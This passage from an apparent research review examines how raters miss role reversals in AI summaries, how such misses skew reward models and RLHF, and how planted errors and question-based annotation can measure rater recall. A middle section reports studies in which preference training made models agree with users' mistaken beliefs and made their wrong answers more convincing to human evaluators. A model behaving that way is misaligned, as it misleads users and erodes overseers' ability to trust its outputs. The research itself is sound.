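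Using AI to look for missed errors does not fully solve this problem, because AI checkers miss errors too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the models they tested most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. When the researchers replaced such details with similar but false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of them. It had apparently missed the originals because they matched its training data. Raters may also miss such details because they match what the raters already know. If neither a rater nor an AI checker flags a detail, it never reaches the reviewers and the error is not counted.

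Planted errors would show how often raters miss each kind of error, but not how common each kind is in real output. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* found that the mix of errors researchers generate can differ greatly from the mix models produce. To estimate how many role reversals are missing from a set of labels, researchers would need to measure raters' recall with planted errors and the frequency of reversals with a thorough check of real output.

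## Preference feedback: how a missed error becomes a training signal

If a second reader notices that a summary has the wrong person giving a warning, they can correct its faithfulness label. A preference label is harder to correct because it records only which of two answers the rater chose. If the chosen answer contains a role reversal, the label doesn't show whether the rater missed it or noticed it and still preferred that answer. Either way, training treats the choice as evidence that the chosen answer is better.

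### How choices become scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Each answer has a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater picks the first answer:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it scores 2.5 points higher, it has a 92% chance.

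Training works backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which shrinks as the winner's lead grows. Suppose raters compare A and B many times and A wins a share p of the comparisons. If d is A's lead, the average penalty is:

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − p, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives:

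d = log(p / (1 − p))

If A wins three-quarters of the comparisons, for example, the best-fitting lead is log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that wins less than half the time gets the lower score, whatever the raters' reasons. Raters usually judge each pair only once, so in practice p is the share of wins among many similar pairs.

### A faithful answer that loses

Suppose one answer correctly says that the auditor warned the chair, and another says that the chair warned the auditor. In this example, with invented numbers, the second answer's better writing adds 0.5 to its score on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a rater who notices the role reversal subtracts 3. A rater who misses it is more likely to prefer the second answer, so training can reward the error.

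For raters who notice the error, the faithful answer leads by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so they choose it 92.4% of the time. The others see only the difference in style. For them the faithful answer trails by 0.5, and they choose it 37.8% of the time. If 20% of raters notice, the faithful answer's share of wins is:

0.2 × 0.924 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.487

The faithful answer wins 48.7% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the answer with the role reversal slightly higher. The faithful answer loses because most raters don't notice the reversal, even though no rater in this example likes role reversals. It would win half of the comparisons if about 22% of raters noticed.

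| Raters who notice | Faithful answer wins | Its lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | −0.50 |
| 20% | 48.7% | −0.05 |
| 22.4% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 65.1% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 81.5% | 1.48 |
| 100% | 92.4% | 2.50 |

Missed errors weaken the training signal even when the faithful answer wins. If half the raters notice the error, the faithful answer's lead is 0.62, about a quarter of what it would be if they all did. A role-reversed answer could then still win if its style were better by more than 1.5.

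The example also assumes that the wrong answer is better written. If the two were equally well written and 20% of raters noticed the error, the faithful answer would win 59% of the time. In a dataset where accuracy and style are unrelated, the reward model could therefore learn to penalize role reversals, but too weakly. The risk is greater if answers with errors tend to be better written. That could happen when a role reversal turns a strange event into an ordinary one, which may read more smoothly.

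### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more labels makes the result in this example worse. The role-reversed answer finishes ahead about 60% of the time with 101 comparisons and more than 99% of the time with 10,001. Raters choose the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one, and a larger sample measures that preference more precisely.

Random noise has a different effect. Suppose every rater notices the error, but a software fault flips a random share f of the labels. The faithful answer's share of wins changes from p to:

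(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

The faithful answer still wins most comparisons as long as the fault flips fewer than half the labels. If the fault flips 40% of them, the faithful answer wins 58.5% of the time, and collecting more labels makes its lead clearer.

Careless raters are a source of this kind of noise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a standard model in which an annotator is either committed to the task or labels at random. If the 80% who miss the role reversal labeled at random, the faithful answer would again win 58.5% of the time. It loses in the original example because those raters read the answers and choose the better-written one, which does more harm for this pair than random labeling.

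*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested random noise on 300,000 preference labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noise-free versions. The results still followed the trend the researchers' theory predicted, though the fit was slightly looser. They suggest more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that rater effects tend to average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. Effects that persistently push judgments in the same direction can survive averaging, even if the raters are independent of one another. The paper is about raters working under stress and presents no new data, but the same reasoning applies to a blind spot that raters share.

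### Close calls and hidden differences

A near-even split between two answers can mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better and few raters can tell. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small difference in quality. Xing separates them with a second formula:

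log odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Δ is how much better A would seem after full consideration, β is how much of that difference affects the rater's choice, and η is a default preference, such as one for a familiar format. In the worked case, Δ is the 3 points for the error and η is the −0.5 for style. When 20% of raters notice the error, the log odds are −0.05, so β is about 0.15.

A developer sees only the −0.05. Two faithful answers of nearly equal quality would produce the same figure, and so would many other combinations of η, β and Δ. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not solve the problem.

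The ranking can be wrong even if most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is better than B and B is better than C. A beats each of the others about 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. For every 100 comparisons of each pair, B has 40 + 88 = 128 wins and A has 60 + 60 = 120, so B ranks first.

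An output with a role reversal could get a high score if raters see some differences more easily than others. Suppose output A is faithful, B contains a role reversal, and C repeats B word for word except that it also gets a date wrong. Raters would notice the wrong date when comparing C with B, because the rest of the text is identical, but not when comparing C with A, which is worded differently. B would then get a high score mostly because raters preferred it to C.

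Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. No single set of scores could explain the votes, even after allowing for chance. But the mismatch was small and could also have come from combining votes across different users and prompts.

Response times might help distinguish close calls from hidden differences. In one dataset, 25 people comparing the angles of bars took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing therefore recommends recording how long raters take. But this may not help with errors that raters never notice. Huang and Staub's readers generally didn't pause at the errors they missed, and a rater who sees only a clear difference in style could choose quickly.

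### Early evidence from human ratings

The study by Hosking and colleagues provides early evidence that preference scores give too little weight to accuracy. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did.

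The study has some evidence that people failed to notice these errors, rather than noticing them and not minding. The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall scores, and their scores were more closely related to the errors than those of the group that didn't check. Looking for errors seems to have made people take them into account. The analysis covers only errors that crowdworkers reported, so it can't show how much weight people gave to errors the checkers missed.

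In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either cautiously or assertively. They then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own annotations.

| Tone of answer | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
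| Ordinary | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. If every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught roughly 58% of the misrepresentations in cautious answers, 33% in ordinary ones and 13% in assertive ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five writing styles.

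People also tended to give assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. An assertive answer may therefore benefit both because raters like its style and because they notice fewer of its errors. The worked case includes only the benefit from style.

The study did not count role reversals separately, so these percentages can't replace the assumed 20%. The 21% recall of Cecil and Freedman's annotators can't replace it either, because it was measured on errors in medical answers.

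### What later work adds

Later studies suggest that errors affect people's choices more when they are visible in the answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an AI model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. In a Bradley-Terry model, citations that supported a claim were associated with a higher chance of winning (coefficient 0.285), and so were irrelevant citations, to almost the same degree (0.273).

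These are correlations, and the voters were users judging answers to their own questions, not paid raters. Still, the results are consistent with people valuing citations without opening them. Checking a citation means reading another document, just as finding a role reversal means going back to the source.

By contrast, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people were less likely to choose an answer whose inline citations did not match its reference list. Readers can see that mismatch without leaving the answer. People give accuracy some weight, but they seem to penalise the errors that are easiest to find.

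Reward models can give style more weight than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that isolated features such as length and list formatting. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of the tests. A reward model that overvalues style could score a well-written answer containing a role reversal above a faithful answer, even if most raters chose the faithful one.

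*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make the models rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. Missed errors could create such conflicts, since some raters would reject a response containing a role reversal and others would choose it.

Reward models also appear to respond to wording more than meaning. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 of them on altered prompts and answers, and 21 did not remain reliable. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms was among the most damaging changes. The researchers suspect that the models had learned which styles and phrases tend to be preferred. "The auditor warned the chair" and "the chair warned the auditor" contain the same words, so a model that relied mainly on matching words would have trouble telling them apart even if its training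 labels were perfect.

Tests with planted errors may make reward models look better at checking facts than they are. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark, collected wrong answers both by telling models to include subtle factual errors and by taking mistakes from ordinary answers. The mistakes from ordinary answers were harder for reward models to detect.

### From the reward model to the language model

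Training a language model to get higher rewards can turn a small bias into a larger one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a standard method that rewards a model for high-scoring answers but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

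The number k measures how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. Suppose a model reverses the roles in 10% of its answers before training and otherwise answers faithfully. In the worked case, the role reversal has a reward advantage of 0.05, and with k = 10 its share rises to about 16%. If every rater had noticed the error, the faithful answer would have a reward advantage of 2.5, and even with k = 1 the share of role reversals would fall below 1%. Most of the harm in this example comes from losing that reduction.

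Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers and picked the one with the highest reward, agreement with the user's mistake increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

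Shapira and colleagues also prove that a bias in raters' choices can create this difference in reward. A rater may know that the user is wrong and still prefer a kind answer, so sycophancy can arise without anyone missing an error. But training depends only on which answers score higher, so the same reasoning would apply to role reversals that raters miss.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

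Preference training may make a model's errors harder for people to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reading questions and programming problems. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which they could see on the screen. Ten university students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

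| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increase was 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward model and 18.3 points for programming. The models' answers barely became more accurate. The programming reward imitated the simple tests people tend to write and did not come from preference labels.

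Wen and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. They did not count role reversals or referent swaps separately, so the results do not show whether these errors became harder to catch.

There are also serious doubts about how well the experiment represents ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received such a short extract that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

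Chandna and colleagues repeated the general reward model training with a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate. That problem also disappeared with the newer model and shortened passages, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two settings.

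*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that leaving out the passage was realistic because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. But their own evaluators had the passage, and most raters check at least some claims. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when nobody checks the source during training than of how much ordinary preference training misleads people.

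### Forgetting a choice and missing an error

Raters can also fail to notice that someone has changed their recorded choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers for 20 prompts each. On four of the prompts, Wu used the next page to present the answer they had rejected as their choice and ask them why they had selected it. Participants reported the swap in only 9% of the 200 trials.

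AI models sorted the explanations by which answer they described. In 21% of the trials, people justified the exchanged answer using details from it. In 34.5%, they described the answer they had originally chosen, without reporting the exchange, so some may have remembered their choice at some level. Another 35.5% of the explanations were too vague to match to either answer.

Choice blindness is a different failure from missing an error in the text. Wu exchanged the answers after people had chosen, and the explanation page showed only one answer. People therefore had to remember which answer they had picked to notice the exchange, whereas noticing a role reversal requires a rater to compare an answer with the source before choosing. Someone could do either task perfectly and fail at the other, so the 91% of exchanges that went unreported is not an estimate of how many role reversals raters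 miss.

The experiment shows that people can give a sensible explanation for a choice they never made. An explanation a rater writes afterwards is therefore weak evidence that they checked the answer before choosing it.

Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels on reward models by reversing a random share of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. The table shows how much less often a small reward model trained on the altered data agreed with the unaltered labels of a separate test set.

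| Training labels reversed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The small drops in accuracy with up to 30% of labels reversed are what we would expect from random noise, which narrows the gap in reward between two answers but usually leaves the better one ahead. The gap shrank much faster than accuracy fell, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected answers, though for a larger model this took about 33%.

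Reversed labels did much more damage when they were concentrated in close comparisons. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest differences in reward or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clearest pairs left the reward model largely intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed its ability to distinguish good answers from bad. Missed role reversals would also be concentrated in certain pairs, those where one answer has a hidden error, so a low overall rate of wrong labels would not show that the wrong labels were harmless.

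If the same kinds of raters label the test set, the wrong reward model can score higher on accuracy. In the worked case, a reward model that ranks the role reversal first agrees with 51.3% of the raters' choices, while one that correctly ranks the faithful answer first agrees with 48.7%.

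## Annotation designs that make raters check who did what

A rater can approve a sentence without working out who did what. Some annotation designs try to prevent this by requiring an answer about each event. Researchers have tested several of these designs with human raters, while others are only proposals. None of the human tests described below counted role reversals separately.

### Turning a sentence into questions

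Cattan and colleagues developed QASemConsistency, the design that deals most directly with roles. It breaks each sentence of an output into short question-answer pairs, such as "Who warned someone? The auditor", and raters check each one against the source. The idea comes from a school of formal semantics that treats a sentence as a list of separate facts about an event. "The auditor warned the chair about the loans" becomes four facts: there was a warning, the auditor gave it, the chair received it, and it concerned the loans. Because the questions use ordinary words, raters need no training in linguistics.

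The procedure has four steps:

1. **Writing.** A language model finds the verbs in the output, and nouns that describe events, such as "examination". It writes questions and answers about them without looking at the source.
2. **Cleaning.** An annotator deletes pairs that make no sense or misstate the output, which takes less than an hour for 500 pairs.
3. **Name check.** Raters decide whether the source mentions or implies each answer. If it doesn't, every pair with that answer counts as unsupported.
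4. **Role check.** Raters decide whether the source supports each remaining pair. The source is on the left of the screen and the output on the right, and all the pairs for one verb appear together.

The table applies the two checks to the running example, in which the auditor warned the bank's chair about the loans and the chair later told the regulator that nothing was wrong.

| Error in the summary | Question and answer | Name check | Role check |
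|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | Who warned someone? The chair | Passes | **Fails** |
| Role reversal | Who was warned? The auditor | Passes | **Fails** |
| Referent swap | Who told someone something? The auditor | Passes | **Fails** |
| Plausible substitution | Who was warned? The chief executive | **Fails** | Not needed |

Every name in a role reversal comes from the source, so raters can't catch the error in the name check and have to catch it in the role check. They should catch the plausible substitution earlier, in the name check, unless they think "chief executive" is another term for the chair.

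The questions may help most with referent swaps that contain no wrong name. "The auditor warned the chair and later told the regulator that nothing was wrong" doesn't repeat the subject before "told". Answering "Who told someone something?" with "the auditor" lets a rater see the mistake. It is less certain that the questions help with pronouns. In one example from Cattan and colleagues, the answer lists both "he" and the man it refers to, but a rater who saw only "he" would still face the ambiguity.

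### What the questions catch and what they let through

Crowdworkers used the method to judge 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and search engines' answers, with three workers per pair. Each sentence produced 6.3 pairs on average. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some pairs and not others, so a single verdict on the whole clause would not have shown which part was wrong. On the news summaries, agreement between workers had a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.35 for earlier annotators, who had marked unsupported words in summaries from the same dataset.

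Cattan and colleagues also compared the two sets of verdicts on 74 of these summaries. The workers who answered questions found something unsupported in 10 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed. The researchers reviewed these 10 and judged that the workers were right about seven and wrong about one, and that the other two could go either way. The workers did not pass any summary that the earlier annotators had marked as wrong.

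This is the best direct evidence that questions help raters find more errors, but it comes from a small sample of summaries by older models. The workers had also received detailed instructions and personal feedback, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement. The error the researchers describe concerns the purpose of some talks, not who did what.

The results also matched people's comparisons between summaries. Raters judged which summary in each of 37 pairs was more consistent with its source. The difference in the share of supported answers had a correlation of 0.73 with these judgments, compared with 0.11 for the earlier word marks. A developer could therefore use the questions to inform preference labels as well as faithfulness labels, at least when raters are meant to compare accuracy.

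Raters who judge each pair separately can still pass a false sentence. Suppose the auditor warned the chair about the loans, and the chair warned the auditor about the audit fee. A summary says, "The chair warned the auditor about the loans." The chair did warn someone, the auditor did receive a warning, and someone did give a warning about the loans. A rater who takes each pair literally will pass all three, although the sentence is false. A more specific question, such as "Who gave the warning about the loans?", would catch this error. The method also misses errors in how events relate to each other. Cattan and colleagues note that it would treat missing a train and arriving late as equivalent to arriving late and missing a train.

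Raters can check only the relations that the model writes questions about. The model scored 75.9 out of 100 for verbs and 72.4 for event nouns, so it gets some relations wrong or leaves them out. Missing questions are less likely to hide a role reversal, which makes two answers wrong, than a referent swap, which may affect only one. If the model left out one question in five at random, raters would have no question about the wrong name in 20% of referent swaps that affect one answer, but both questions would be missing for only 4% of role reversals.

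### High agreement, unknown recall

A kappa of 0.72 measures how much the workers agreed on the questions they were asked. It doesn't show that they found 72% of the errors, because raters who miss the same errors also agree with each other.

An earlier project shows that recall can be much lower than agreement. For *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (2018), FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues had one crowdworker write questions about who did what in a sentence and two others check them. The checkers agreed on whether a question was valid 90.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.51), and 95.7% of the material they accepted was correct. But against a fuller list for 100 verbs, recall fell from 85.4% before the check to 72.4% after it. The writers had left out some roles, which the checkers could not add, and the checkers rejected some good questions.

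Raters agreed closely in the line-by-line checking that Subbiah and colleagues tested, but they found only two-thirds of the errors on the study's final list. *LongEval* (2023) found that people agree more when they judge small units than when they rate a whole summary. However, raters who agree more may still be missing the same errors.

### Keeping the source in view

People in Ferreira's experiments answered from memory, and the questions about who did what caused many of their mistakes. An annotation design that relies on such questions could therefore introduce its own errors.

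Weiss, Kretzschmar and colleagues, in *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior*, gave 92 students either easy or difficult questions about the same sentences. After reading about a chef who distracted a waiter, for example, students in the easy group had to say whether a chef did something, while those in the difficult group had to say whether the waiter distracted the chef. Accuracy was 93.6% on the easy questions and 82.7% on the difficult ones. Students who expected difficult questions were more likely to reread, but their answers were no more accurate when they did.

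Being able to look back at the text still helps comprehension. Weiss and colleagues describe an experiment by Schotter, Tran and Rayner in which comprehension fell when a row of x's replaced words that people had just read. People probably reread mostly when they are confused, and rereading brings them up to the level of those who understood the first time.

These results favour keeping the source on the screen, as Cattan and colleagues do. But Bader and Meng's participants misread many German sentences that were in front of them, and a long source can be open at the wrong page. The design could also require raters to select the line that supports each answer, which would show whether they had found the right line.

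Phrasing may matter too, since Büttner found that people miss more wrong names in questions than in statements. Cattan and colleagues advise raters to turn each question-answer pair into a statement, so that "What did someone open? An investigation" becomes "Someone opened an investigation". This might help for the same reason, but they did not test the advice separately.

### Other ways to force the comparison

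The next table separates designs that researchers have tried with people from those that are still proposals.

| Design | What the rater does | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Source first | Answers "Who warned whom about the loans?" from the source, then sees the summary | No |
| Paired choice | Chooses between "The auditor warned the chair" and "The chair warned the auditor" | No |
| Practice on one error type | Studies and corrects role reversals before starting work | Only for related tasks |
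| Marking | Highlights the wrong words | Yes, but not for role reversals |
| Correction | Rewrites the sentence to match the source | Yes, but not for role reversals |

Raters can answer a question from the source before they see the summary, so that they can't confuse a wrong name in the summary with the right one. Kamas and colleagues' participants sometimes did this: when later asked for the correct name, they gave the wrong one they had just read. But in Reder and Kusbit's experiments, people who had just studied the right fact still overlooked the wrong name, so the form should show the rater's answer next to the summary's. Someone also has to write a question that identifies the right event without revealing what the summary says about it.

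**Paired choice.** The rater sees two sentences that differ only in who did what and picks the one that matches the source. This is a good test because there is nothing else to judge, but guesses are right half the time. If a share *k* of raters know the answer and the rest guess at random, accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so 80% accuracy means only 60% knew. Unsure raters may also prefer the more ordinary event, so a fair test would include sources in which the surprising version is correct. Raters need a "neither" option in case the summary has some other error. A high score would show only that raters can see a role reversal when someone points it out.

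Raters often leave even glaring errors unmarked. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), translators and other bilingual people highlighted errors in German translations and then scored the translations. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators marked the random words only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for specialists using a more detailed scheme that also required them to classify each error.

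The first group still scored the damaged translation below the original 86% of the time, so some of them must have noticed the nonsense without marking it.

Role reversals are also awkward to mark. In "the chair warned the auditor", the rater could highlight either name, both names or the whole clause, and every word also appears in the source.

Asking raters to correct a sentence shows exactly what they think is wrong with it. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators edit machine translations into which the researchers had put 13 serious errors, such as added negations and changed numbers. The translators found most of the errors, but they had to work through the source sentence by sentence, which someone checking a summary might not do.

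Asking raters for corrections could also introduce errors into correct text. Bader and Meng's participants tended to "correct" implausible sentences into ordinary ones. If a source reports that the chair warned the auditor, a rater looking for something to fix might reverse the roles in an accurate summary. Raters should therefore have to attach the source line that justifies each change.

Training seems promising, but the best evidence doesn't isolate its effect. In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, Roit, Klein and colleagues (2020) repeated the question-writing task that FitzGerald and colleagues had used. They gave 30 crowdworkers short guidelines, two practice rounds and detailed feedback, and kept the best 11. Two of these workers then wrote questions for each verb, and a third combined their work. Recall rose from 70.5% under the earlier method to 95.5%,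 with no loss of precision.

The second writer could account for most of that gain. If each writer independently misses 29.5% of the roles, together they miss only 8.7% (0.295 × 0.295), so recall would be about 91% without any training. The actual effect is probably smaller, because two people are likely to overlook some of the same roles, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the second writer from that of the training.

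Practice on role reversals would also need to improve raters' judgment, not just make them more suspicious, so good practice material would include correct sentences about surprising events. In Kamas and colleagues' experiment, thinking about how Moses differs from Noah improved people's judgment in this way.

### Planting errors to measure recall

Developers can find out how many role reversals their raters miss by planting some. They take outputs they have already checked carefully, swap the roles in a few, and mix these into the raters' ordinary work. Because the developers know where the errors are, they can count the ones raters miss without relying on anyone else to find them.

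If raters catch 20 of 50 planted role reversals, recall is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54% if the 50 results are independent. If ten raters each judged the same five reversals, the uncertainty would be greater because one unusually hard example would affect ten results.

The developers also need to plant comparison errors, such as wrong dates, to tell a blind spot from generally low recall. If the same raters caught 30 of 50 wrong dates, the gap in recall would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 39 points. Showing a blind spot convincingly would take a larger test or a larger gap.

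Once developers know their raters' recall, they can estimate how common an error really is. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set out the calculation for estimating how much rule-breaking content users of Pinterest see:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

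The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that raters wrongly flag. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

When raters report role reversals in 2% of summaries, the true rate is 2% / 40%, or 5%, if their recall is 40% and they raise no false alarms. The two ends of the recall interval give a range of 3.7% to 7.2%. Even a few false alarms change the estimate a great deal.

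| Correct summaries wrongly flagged | Estimated true rate of role reversals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 1.5% | 1.3% |

Developers therefore need to include many summaries known to be correct. If raters flagged none of 300, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, enough to cut the estimate roughly in half. Dobi and colleagues point out that false alarms matter more than recall when measuring something rare. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and raters wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the others, about half of all the flags are wrong.

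An observed rate can also be right by accident, when opposite errors cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes an AI model that labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the correct share, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) added false error marks to translations and asked raters to review all the marks. The researchers expected raters to delete or change nearly every false mark, but the typical rater kept 8.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 13.5% in English–German ones.

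### Making planted errors realistic

Some planted errors are not errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 mistakes it had inserted into scientific papers and judged 33 valid, two not wrong and five ambiguous. In *FLAWS* (2025), people accepted as valid 90% of the errors inserted by one AI model and 97% of those inserted by another. A role reversal can be harmless if the verb is mutual, like "met". If five of the 50 planted role reversals were harmless and raters rightly passed them, recall would be 20 out of 45, or 44%.

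One safeguard is to identify the exact line that each planted error contradicts. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) used this rule to test an AI checker of answers about meetings, and counted the results by type of error. The checker caught 93 of 95 answers that attributed something to the wrong speaker, but only 44 of 56 with a changed number. These figures don't measure the performance of human raters, who might well find changed numbers easier to catch, but the same method would work with them.

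Planted errors also need to be as hard to notice as real ones. Planting random words in a translation only tests whether raters are paying attention. The most useful role reversals turn a surprising event in the source into an ordinary one, because nothing in the summary then prompts raters to check it. Developers should also plant reversals that make an ordinary event surprising, and some where both versions are equally likely. For referent swaps, they could join two sentences so that the wrong person becomes the subject of the second verb.

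If planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, measured recall will be too high and the corrected error rate too low. Developers can check for this by comparing planted errors with real ones found in a thorough review, although that review will miss some of the hardest cases.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Choosing how many errors to plant is difficult because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

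Sorting cell images is a different task from comparing texts, but Bader and Meng's participants also misread implausible sentences more often when such sentences were rarer. Both results suggest that raters will catch a larger share of role reversals when they see one in every second summary than when they see one in every fifty.

A test full of planted errors would therefore overstate recall in ordinary work. Planting them at a realistic rate requires many summaries. A test with 50 role reversals needs 2,500 summaries at a rate of 2%, compared with 500 at 10%. Developers could vary the rate between batches to see how much recall falls as errors become rarer.

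Practice material can contain more errors than the real work does. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. The users labelled images in which 20% of the cells were cancerous, mixed with practice images for which they learned the right answer. When 20% of the practice images were also cancerous, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. Raising the share of cancerous practice images to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms.

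That trade is worthwhile if someone reviews the flagged items before they count as errors. Without review, it could easily make an estimate worse, because even a 1% false-alarm rate matters a lot when only a few summaries are wrong.

Some users in the same experiment gave a probability instead of a yes or no. With the 20% practice set, averaging nine people's probabilities led to fewer misses than counting nine yes-or-no votes. Probability ratings might suit raters who half-notice an error, as some people do in the Moses illusion.

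### What closer checking costs

Checking every relation in a text is slow. At 6.3 pairs a sentence, a ten-sentence summary has about 63 pairs, and three raters would make up to 189 judgments. Cattan and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task covering one news article and two one-sentence summaries. If each of the three workers received that, the labels for one summary sentence cost $2.25, not counting the cost of training workers and removing faulty questions. At that price, rechecking all 74 summaries would cost about $167, or $24 for each of the seven unfaithful summaries that the earlier annotators missed. The cost per error would be much higher with newer models that make fewer mistakes.

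More detail also costs more when raters mark errors. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators typically took 34 seconds to mark and score a passage. The specialists who also classified the errors took 49 seconds and earned twice as much an hour, so their labels cost nearly three times as much. For writing role questions, FitzGerald and colleagues paid 32.7 cents a verb, while Roit and colleagues paid 54.2 cents and got much better recall. Roit and colleagues also used about 60 hours of workers' time and 15 hours of a trainer's time for training.

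Raters who only need to find wrong agents and referents could answer far fewer questions. They would need questions only about events in which two people or organisations could trade places, since most readers would notice the nonsense created by swapping "the auditor" and "the loans". The running example has two such events, the warning and the statement to the regulator. "Who warned whom about the loans?" and "Who told whom that nothing was wrong?" would cover both. The answers would also reveal a wrong chief executive, but not a wrong date or amount, so raters would still need an ordinary check.

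## Combining several raters and adding AI checkers

Developers often collect several labels for the same item because one rater may catch an error that another misses. But some ways of combining the labels find fewer errors than a single rater would.

### Majority votes and single flags

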